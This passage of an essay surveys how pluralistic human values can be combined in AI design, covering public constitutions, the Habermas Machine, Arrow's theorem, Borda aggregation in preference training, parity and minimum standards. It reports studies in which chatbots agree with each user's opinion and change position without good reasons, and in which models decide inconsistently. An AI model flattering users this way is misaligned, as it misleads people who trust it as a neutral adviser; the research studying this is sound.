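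Huang and colleagues also did not test directly whether the models obeyed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. This matters because giving the public a say over the principles did not make the model's answers more like the public's. On a survey of political opinions, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

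Another limitation, more serious for pluralists, is that the participants chose principles one at a time and did not decide what the chatbot should do when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model. Someone might vote for both honesty and kindness but have no say in how the chatbot answers a person who asks whether their novel is any good. The Pittsburgh participants decided fewer things, but they did decide how much a longer drive should count against greater need.

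The agenda was also narrow. The researchers rejected statements such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give it that ability. They asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build one or who should profit from it. This is reasonable for an experiment on training, but a participant who thought the company should stop had nowhere to say so. Excluding people who knew nothing about generative AI also made the panel less representative, since a chatbot may affect someone's job or benefits before they have heard of it.

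The experiment provides little evidence about whether taking part was valuable in itself. Participants cast about 38 votes each on average, did not discuss them with anyone, and shared influence over the outcome with a thousand others and the researchers who edited the statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion between participants could have produced a more considered public view.

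### Statements a group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024, is meant to help groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who contrasted agreement through reasons with coordination by money and power. It works in rounds (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024; *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026).

1. Each member of the group writes an opinion on a question.
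2. One language model drafts several statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts which drafts the members would endorse.
4. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

The participants were people in Britain, and they decided the wording of a statement, not a policy. The researchers measured success mainly by asking people whether they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that just over 56 per cent did, which is a modest advantage, and that the statements included dissenting views instead of simply following the majority.

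A group might prefer a machine-written statement because it expresses everyone's concerns fairly or because it leaves out an awkward one, so the preference alone is not evidence that the process preserved a value. Suppose five neighbours discuss a bypass, and one of them cares about an old orchard on the route. "The council should reduce traffic while respecting the local environment" may please all five and still leave the orchard unprotected. To find out whether the process protects such values, researchers would need to follow a group's statement through to a decision and compare that decision with one made without the machine.

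Critics have questioned whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted people to structure discussion to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argued in the same year that choosing what to optimise implies a view of what deliberation is for. Both objections apply to a machine that searches for the statement with the most predicted support. Predicted support is a proxy, and a discussion can be worthwhile even if people still disagree at the end but understand their disagreement better.

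*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this by defining "common ground" as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. A statement can also record where the group disagrees, and people can then vote or negotiate. For example, the neighbours could agree that the orchard is the real point of dispute. This would be more useful than a bland compromise, though they would still have the harder task of resolving the dispute.

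The machine also does not inform people about the issue. *Democratic AI is Possible* notes that it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If none of the neighbours knows about the orchard, redrafting will not bring it up.

Time is another obstacle. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions far faster than a human mediator, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Whether this is a good idea depends on why people should take part. A representative that accurately reflected a person's views might be enough to discover omitted values, and it could attend every meeting. But if taking part is valuable in itself, people lose much of that value when software takes their place. The father with the care home, for example, would hardly feel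 included if his children consulted a simulation of him, even a good one.

WeBuildAI is somewhere in between. Its models also voted on people's behalf, but only after those people had spent hours working out what they thought, and some changed their minds while doing so.

### Why the discussion should continue

UTOPIA, WeBuildAI and the public constitution gathered views mainly during design. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that deliberation should last as long as the system does.

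1. Designers have to decide what words such as "safe" mean before they can build a system that is safe.
2. Such words are vague, and the values behind them can conflict without sharing a common measure.
3. Mathematics can make a definition precise, but it cannot show that the definition was the right one to choose.
4. The choice is therefore political, and the people it affects should help to make it.
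5. A system changes how people behave and creates situations that nobody foresaw, so they need to be able to reopen the choice.

Dobbe and colleagues think most work on AI answers only part of this problem. Some researchers treat unclear values as something they don't yet know and try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, an approach similar to Regan's view that every pair of options has a ranking. Some critics think no system can represent the variety of human values, and favour refusing certain systems altogether. Other researchers choose a definition of fairness and check results against it. Each approach is useful but leaves out something the others address.

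They apply Chang's idea of parity to groups, which stretches it. Two townspeople may disagree about a road even if each ranks every option completely, so a disagreement need not involve options on a par. The fourth step still holds despite this objection, because if people disagree and no fact about value settles the matter, somebody has to decide, and it is fair to ask who.

The framework divides development into four stages, each with its own dilemma. Australia's robodebt scheme, which the framework does not discuss, illustrates what might go wrong at each stage.

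- *Specification*: designers need to include enough people to be legitimate, but still reach a decision. The Australian government could have included welfare claimants in setting the scheme's aims.
- *Choosing what the system can represent*: leaving out a feature may hide something important, while including it may distort it. A claimant with irregular work could have warned officials that a year's income says little about any one fortnight.
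- *Optimisation*: a system can meet its specification in testing and still fail among real people. Counting the debts it raised would not have shown how many were false.
- *Use*: people need to be able to leave the system or change it. Claimants who needed the money could not leave, and to object they had to disprove the debt.

Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent at each stage, following Elizabeth Anderson's argument that disagreement keeps a majority's decisions open to correction. If people still cannot agree, designers should keep open the option of not building the system. Collective Constitutional AI did not offer participants that option, and most consultations don't either. *Power to the People?* (2022) adds that abstaining can be a form of participation, so an organiser who counts only the people who turned up will miss anyone who stayed away in protest.

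The framework protects people only if somebody has to respond to their dissent. Otherwise, officials can hear a claimant's warning at all four stages and ignore it every time. Continuing deliberation also takes much more time, and the people most affected by a benefit system may be the least able to attend another meeting. A standing right to appeal, with a deadline for the reply, would require less of them than constant consultation. Dobbe and colleagues present their framework as a way of thinking about development and do not test whether projects that use it preserve more of what people value.

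### A different programme for technology

Including people in a project matters less if a few companies decide which projects there will be. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) raise this concern in *How AI Fails Us*. Siddarth later helped run Collective Constitutional AI.

They criticise the aim of building autonomous systems that match and then surpass human intelligence. They think it encourages companies to replace workers instead of helping them, and concentrates money and decisions in a small group of engineers. Their example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in one year through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They estimate that this was roughly as much investment per employee as the Soviet planning agency controlled in 1975.

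They propose three principles instead.

- *Complementarity*: technology should extend what people and institutions can do, and developers should reject the goal of automating human labour.
- *Participation*: people should help to set goals as well as to achieve them. Communities whose data trains a model should have a say in its design and use, and a share of any profit.
- *Mutualism*: many different technologies should develop alongside one another, and organisations should report how each one affects the distribution of wealth and power.

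The second principle addresses the complaint about unpaid labour. Someone who writes an encyclopedia article or labels a photograph may contribute to a model without receiving either payment or influence. These are separate remedies, so neither paying a community for its data nor giving it a seat on a committee would by itself provide both.

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues called the pursuit of autonomous AI unproductive as well as dangerous. The charge that it is unproductive looks weaker now that AI systems are far more capable, but their point about who decides matters more as the systems succeed. Rejecting automation in general also seems too broad for a pluralist, because a machine that takes over a dangerous or tedious job may leave people more time for things they value, provided they still have an income.

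Their most ambitious example is Taiwan, where activists built online platforms for public discussion and one of them, Audrey Tang, became digital minister. More than half of the country's 24 million people had taken part in two of these platforms, vTaiwan and Join. Siddarth and colleagues also describe citizens and businesses sharing data from thousands of sensors. This data gave a better picture of the environment than central sensors did and let communities contribute to environmental policy.

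They admit that they cannot measure what such projects achieve overall, because governments and researchers do not try to measure the kinds of value involved. Pluralists should have some sympathy, since a single score for participation would encourage organisers to collect clicks. But researchers can still gather specific evidence. Taiwan's turnout shows that participation can reach far beyond a workshop of 23 people. To learn whether this participation protected anything, researchers could trace proposals from the platforms into law and find out which ones ministers would have adopted anyway.

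## How differing values can be combined in one decision

After people explain what they want, someone still has to turn their answers into one policy, and those answers may conflict. Suppose a clinic asks its patients how they would like to book appointments. Booking could be automatic, through a website and a phone menu; staffed, with a receptionist answering every call; or mixed, with software taking the first details and a receptionist finishing the booking. The patients fall into three groups of equal size.

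| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who book late at night | Automatic | Mixed | Staffed |
| Patients with complicated conditions | Mixed | Staffed | Automatic |
| Patients who hate repeating themselves | Staffed | Automatic | Mixed |

The patients in the bottom row want a person to answer, but they would sooner deal with one machine than explain everything twice.

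Two of the three groups prefer the automatic plan to the mixed one, two prefer the mixed plan to the staffed one, and two prefer the staffed plan to the automatic one. Whichever plan the clinic adopts, two groups will prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

A manager could hide the cycle by having the patients vote in two rounds. If the first vote is between mixed and staffed, mixed wins and then loses to automatic. If the first vote is between automatic and mixed, automatic wins and then loses to staffed. The plan held back for the final vote always wins, so the manager decides the outcome by choosing which plan to hold back.

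### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. He showed that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking meets all four of these conditions.

- *Any rankings*: the rule works however people rank the options.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
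- *Independence*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's.

A simpler result, which has a short proof, replaces the ban on dictators with the stronger requirement that the rule treat all groups alike and all options alike.

1. By independence and equal treatment, a two-to-one majority must have the same effect whichever groups and options are involved.
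2. If such a majority always won, the clinic's ranking would run in a circle. If it always lost, the ranking would run in a circle the other way. It must therefore always produce a tie.
3. Now suppose the groups change their minds. One ranks staffed first, automatic second and mixed last. Another ranks automatic, mixed, staffed. The third ranks automatic, staffed, mixed.
4. Automatic beats staffed by two to one, so they tie. Staffed beats mixed by two to one, so they tie as well. Automatic must then tie with mixed.
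5. But all three groups prefer automatic to mixed, so the tie breaks unanimity.

Arrow's own theorem is stronger because it also covers rules that give some people more say than others, as long as nobody is a dictator.

Many sets of rankings cause no trouble, so the theorem does not rule out every fair group decision. If the patients who hate repeating themselves ranked the mixed plan second instead of last, it would beat both of the other plans. The theorem also uses only the order in which people rank things. Harsanyi avoided its result by also using how strongly people prefer each option. If the clinic did the same, it would need a way to compare one patient's annoyance with another's, and patients would have a reason to exaggerate.

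The theorem does not depend on value pluralism either, since all three groups might care only about their own convenience. But it applies to values as well as to people. A manager working alone might rank the plans by speed, by personal contact and by cost, then prefer one plan to another when it ranks higher on at least two of the three. If those rankings matched the rows of the table, the manager's preferences would form the same cycle. A dictator would then be a single value that settled every comparison, which is what a pluralist wants to avoid.

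### Averaging in preference training

Companies that train chatbots have to combine preferences too. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Software learns to score answers in a way that fits these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that this method implicitly combines people's preferences by Borda count. An option's Borda score is, in effect, the share of comparisons it would win against the other options.

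Suppose 55 of 100 patients rank automatic first, mixed second and staffed last, and the other 45 rank mixed first, staffed second and automatic last.

| Plan | Wins against automatic | Wins against mixed | Wins against staffed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mixed | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Staffed | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Mixed comes top because nobody ranks it last, although 55 patients prefer automatic. A Borda count can therefore treat a minority better than a majority vote would, but it violates Arrow's independence condition. If the clinic drops the staffed plan, which nobody ranks first, automatic beats mixed by 55 to 45. Similarly, a chatbot's choice between two answers can depend on which other answers the raters saw.

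Minorities lose out mainly because everyone's preferences are combined into a single score. If 60 per cent of raters like blunt medical advice and 40 per cent like gentle advice, blunt answers score higher, and a chatbot that simply maximises the score will be blunt even with people who prefer gentleness. Developers usually discourage a chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some variety. But Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *VALUEFLOW*, citing 2025 work by Gölz and colleagues, that optimising for average preferences can blur the diversity of people's values. Answers might also grow alike for other reasons, such as chatbots learning from much the same text.

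The raters' choices also don't show how firmly they held them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of someone who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon, or found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or started without a preference and reasoned their way to one. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, so software that learns from it will treat an arbitrary pick as a preference.

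### What alignment research assumes about value

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend or in line with their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) reviews what 94 papers on the subject take values to be. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility in some form. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values they meant.

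Some of these figures are less surprising given how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four well-known papers, most of them about training AI on human preferences, and looked at the most cited work from 2016 to 2024 that referred to them. Research that grew out of other work, or appeared later, had little chance of being included.

One review of the field's papers concludes, among other things, that the field is committed to monism. The evidence for this is weak, because the review's annotators agreed on whether a paper was monist or pluralist only 54 per cent of the time. Maximising utility doesn't show that the field is monist either, because a utility function can add up scores for pleasure, knowledge and friendship, each of which matters for its own sake. But adding them up assumes that some rate of exchange exists between them. The field has probably not examined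 that assumption, since four out of five of its papers give no description of what "values" means.

### Keeping every reasonable option open

One alternative to a single score is to remove only the dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another is at least as good by every value and better by at least one. For example, the staffed plan would dominate a plan that hired the same receptionists at the same cost but closed the phone line at noon. The automatic, mixed and staffed plans would all stay on the list.

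Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues considered several values together when studying how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs deteriorate during the longer journeys. The researchers used past records to simulate hundreds of policies and compared total deaths, differences between regions, transport distance and the severity of the illnesses treated. They could then discard any policy that another policy beat on at least one measure and matched or beat on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

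Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that such a list only postpones the trade-off, because the system must still pick one option when it acts. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the single scale. It can choose arbitrarily, which he thinks abandons the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical if there are many decisions.

He is right that the list does not determine the choice, but his objection to arbitrary choice is too strong. If two booking plans really are incommensurable, a clinic that tosses a coin between them has made no mistake about their value. Asking people is also practical for a decision that comes up every few years, but much less so for a self-driving car, which has to weigh safety against comfort and progress at every moment.

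Wang also objects that the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both undominated, because each is better than the other on at least one value. A booking plan that saved every caller ten seconds but lost one urgent referral a week would stay on the clinic's list for the same reason. To remove it, the clinic has to judge that no sensible weighting of speed against safety could favour it. That is still a judgement about weights, though much less precise than a single rate of exchange.

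### Minimum standards, then a free choice

The clinic could instead set a few minimum standards and let patients choose among the plans that meet them. If one standard is that every patient must be able to speak to a person, the automatic plan fails. Only two plans remain, so a cycle is impossible, and the mixed plan beats the staffed plan by two groups to one.

But a different standard would give a different winner. If nobody may wait more than a minute to start booking, the staffed plan fails, and the automatic plan beats the mixed one. A manager who knew the rankings could choose the standard to get the result they wanted, just as they could choose the order of the votes. The clinic therefore needs a reason for each standard that does not depend on which plan it eliminates, such as the fact that some patients cannot use a website.

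Healthcare planners face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply years of life by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how healthy those years are. Herlitz (2025) compares two imaginary technologies that cost the same.

| Technology | Gain in quality of life | Extra years of life | Total in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
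| P | 0.2 × 8 years = 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Q | 0.5 × 8 years = 4 | 8 | 12 |

Someone who maximises QALYs must choose Q. If the gains are listed separately, neither technology dominates the other, and either choice is permissible. A version of Q that added seven years instead of eight would still be ruled out. Herlitz also suggests that a health plan could let treatments qualify in more than one way, such as by extending life or by improving it.

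Planners who accept that two options are incommensurable still need to fund one of them. In *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, Herlitz describes a two-step method in which planners first discard the options that the agreed criteria rule out, then choose among the rest for reasons that come from the community's commitments. Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, argues that a good decision process can supply such reasons and so act as a tiebreaker. Cost-effectiveness and concern for the worst off still constrain the decision, and public deliberation settles what they leave open.

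Herlitz argues against calling the remaining options equally good, because exact ties in health benefits are extremely rare, so the public would hardly ever have anything to decide. The small improvement argument adds that if P and Q were exactly equal, one extra day of life from P would make P better, and planners would have to choose it regardless of what the community had chosen.

*Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* recommends that the process follow a framework called "Accountability for Reasonableness", under which a health service publishes what it covers and why, involves the people affected, and lets them challenge and revise its decisions. Herlitz acknowledges that the more the criteria leave open, the more room there is for officials' prejudices, and publishing reasons helps with this risk.

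Free choice can waste resources if nobody coordinates it. Suppose two towns each choose between cancer screening, which produces more health overall, and a service for severely ill patients. The criteria permit either. The severe-illness service would do equally well in both towns, but screening would work slightly better in the northern town. If the northern town picks the severe-illness service and the southern town picks screening, both choices are permissible, but the combined result is worse than if they had swapped. Herlitz accepts that such losses could be large across a whole health system. The towns can avoid them by talking before they choose, without anyone ranking one service above the other.

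### Several systems, and three kinds of pluralism

Perhaps the clinic could combine the plans by running both a website and a staffed phone line and letting each patient use either. That would suit the night workers and the patients who hate repeating themselves, and a receptionist could also handle complicated cases.

The groups still share the same doctors, however. If the website releases Tuesday's appointments at midnight, none may be left when the phone line opens at eight. The clinic can reserve some appointments for callers, but deciding how many is the old trade-off between the groups in a smaller form. Two systems also cost more than one. Offering several systems works best when one person's choice takes little from anyone else, as with the language of a website.

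Researchers on pluralistic alignment hope AI can offer this sort of variety with little effort. They generally use three definitions of pluralism from a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues.

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate.
- *Steerable pluralism*: a user can direct the model to answer from a particular perspective.
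- *Distributional pluralism*: across many answers, the model gives each view about as often as a chosen population holds it.

If someone asks how a clinic should take bookings, an Overton model sets out the case for each plan. A steerable model argues for the staffed plan if the user asks it to put personal contact first. A distributional model, asked 300 times on behalf of the clinic's patients, recommends each plan about 100 times. Each approach represents the patients' differences, but the clinic still has to pick a plan.

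Steering a model towards chosen values is also difficult. Kim and colleagues tested whether ten models could express chosen values at chosen strengths. The models responded unevenly to requests for more or less of a value, and when a request combined several values, a strong one tended to dominate. Giving a model a profile of a group's values did help it predict how people would answer survey questions. For one model, Phi-4, accuracy on religious groups rose from 44.5 to 57.4 per cent, which is still too low for it to vote on anyone's behalf.

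### Showing people that they disagree

All three definitions apply to a model's whole set of answers, but each user sees only their own conversation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a chatbot can seem diverse across a population while agreeing with each person. A receptionist might ask about the booking plans and be told that patients need a human voice, while the manager is told that automation is overdue. Both would then come to the meeting believing that a neutral adviser agreed with them.

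Vishwarupe and colleagues want a chatbot in such conversations to admit that its view is one among several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a reason. For example, it should reconsider if the manager produces evidence that most callers hang up before anyone answers, but not if the manager merely repeats that automation is overdue.

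Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two models, with 198 trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both tended to follow the user's opinion, and they seldom had good reasons when they changed position on contested values. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced both. Somebody also had to decide what counted as a good reason, and the researchers acknowledge that different traditions might judge this differently.

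Showing the disagreement lets the manager and the receptionist see that there is a choice to make, though it does not resolve the clinic's cycle. They could easily miss that choice if each had consulted a flattering adviser.

### Handing hard cases to people

Ruth Chang has proposed that AI systems should recognise when options are on a par and leave those cases to people. In a February 2025 talk, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued that current systems must either rank two options or call them equal. She wants them to also be able to report that a choice is hard.

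Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this might work in recruitment. The system compares candidates by criteria people have given it. When two are on a par, it alerts the hiring committee, whose members discuss what matters most in the job and choose between them. Their answer also changes how the system compares later candidates. Chang's team has been trying out the idea in a one-year project with simplified models.

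She thinks people must make these choices themselves, even if a machine could predict them perfectly. This follows from her theory that commitments create reasons, because merely predicting that a committee would make a commitment doesn't create any. Someone who rejects the theory can still support the proposal for a simpler reason, which is that the people who run an organisation and have to answer for it should decide what it stands for.

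According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang accepts that her solution will be expensive. Wang adds that it cannot work where choices are fast or frequent, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Workload matters at the clinic too. If the software flags 10 of the day's 200 bookings, one receptionist can probably handle them. If it flags 80, the clinic has in effect adopted the mixed plan, which one group of patients likes least.

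The system also needs a way to identify hard cases. Wang suggests giving it several scoring models that weight the goals slightly differently, like the utility functions that left the legal and musical careers unranked. If the models rank the options differently, the system treats the choice as hard.

Suppose the automatic plan scores 9 for speed and 3 for personal contact, and the staffed plan scores 5 and 8. If the weight on speed can be anything from 45 to 55 per cent, the staffed plan always wins and the system doesn't flag the choice as hard. If the weight can go up to 60 per cent, the automatic plan wins at the top of the range, by 6.6 to 6.2, and the system flags the choice. Somebody therefore has to decide which weights are reasonable before the system can identify hard cases. That is easier than agreeing on one exact weight, but it isn't a neutral technical decision.

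Chang's account fits one person better than a group. Someone choosing between careers can commit to music and live with the decision. If the clinic has three partners and each commits to a different plan, they still have to choose as a group, and as a group they may rank the plans in a cycle. They can bargain, take turns or draw lots, and they may find a lottery fair if there are good reasons for each plan. But they have to agree on the procedure before they know who will gain from it.

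### Whether some standards should be fixed

Some people think certain values should never be negotiable, whatever a system's users prefer. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

- On the surface, such as language, politeness and date formats, AI should adapt to its users.
- On real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation, it should present the reasonable views.
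- It should not adapt to values that break the fixed limits, even where most people hold them.

The clinic's choice belongs to the middle level. A booking system would break the limits, however popular it was, if the clinic used it to lie about waiting times or to sell places in the queue for bribes.

Their main argument is that people can keep a bad system going by accepting it. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt reported that getting a job through personal connections was common. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half thought taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Using connections may be sensible for someone who needs a job, but an AI system that helped everyone do it would entrench a practice that many of them would like to escape.

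Critics reply that any such set of minimum standards is culturally loaded, and that this one reflects the values of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but answer that each standard can be tested against something other than public opinion: accuracy against the facts, honesty against the system's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably and even-handedly.

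An outside test is a good answer to anyone who thinks accuracy is just a Western taste. It is less effective when people agree about the facts but disagree about what honesty is worth. In some families, relatives expect a doctor to keep a fatal diagnosis from an elderly patient. An outside test can show whether the doctor deceived the patient, but not whether honesty matters more here than sparing someone fear. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI system choose its timing and emphasis but never let it lie for a patient's benefit. Many people would agree with them, for moral reasons that the test does not supply.

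Their floor may also be too low to rule out some popular values that they think AI should not encourage. One of their examples is the physical punishment of children, which about 30 per cent of adults worldwide consider necessary. It is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an AI system could describe its harms accurately and honestly while still advising a parent who wanted to use it. To refuse, the system would need a further standard, such as protecting children from harm. That standard is easy to defend, but it is a moral value like those the critics have in mind.

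Libert and colleagues propose a minimum standard with almost no moral content. It requires only that an AI system act consistently, whatever values it is meant to follow.

1. Rewording a case without changing anything that matters should not change the decision.
2. If one consideration grows steadily more serious, the decision may switch once but should not switch back and forth.
3. The system should not act one way half the time and the other way the other half in identical cases.
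4. It should not choose an option when everyone concerned prefers another that it has permission to choose.

Nine leading models were tested on three simulated dilemmas, including a chemical leak in which the instructions were to wait for legal review but the evidence called for immediate action. No model was consistent across all three. In one case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. This matters to any group that has worked out a compromise, because a clinic's agreed policy does little good if patients who phrase the same request differently get different treatment. The third requirement is the easiest to dispute, because it would penalize a system for tossing a fair coin between two incommensurable options, even if everyone affected had agreed to the coin toss.

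Whoever sets a floor has power over those who must live with it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the practical question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it, and that institutions have to keep answering it. Spizzirri similarly accepts that every institution needs some specifications but objects to those that nobody can revise anymore. Even Kazeev and Phan, who call their floor non-negotiable, want developers to publish each version with reasons and let the communities it affects challenge it. A clinic could likewise apply its rule about speaking to a person to every patient this year and let patients argue for a different rule at the next review.
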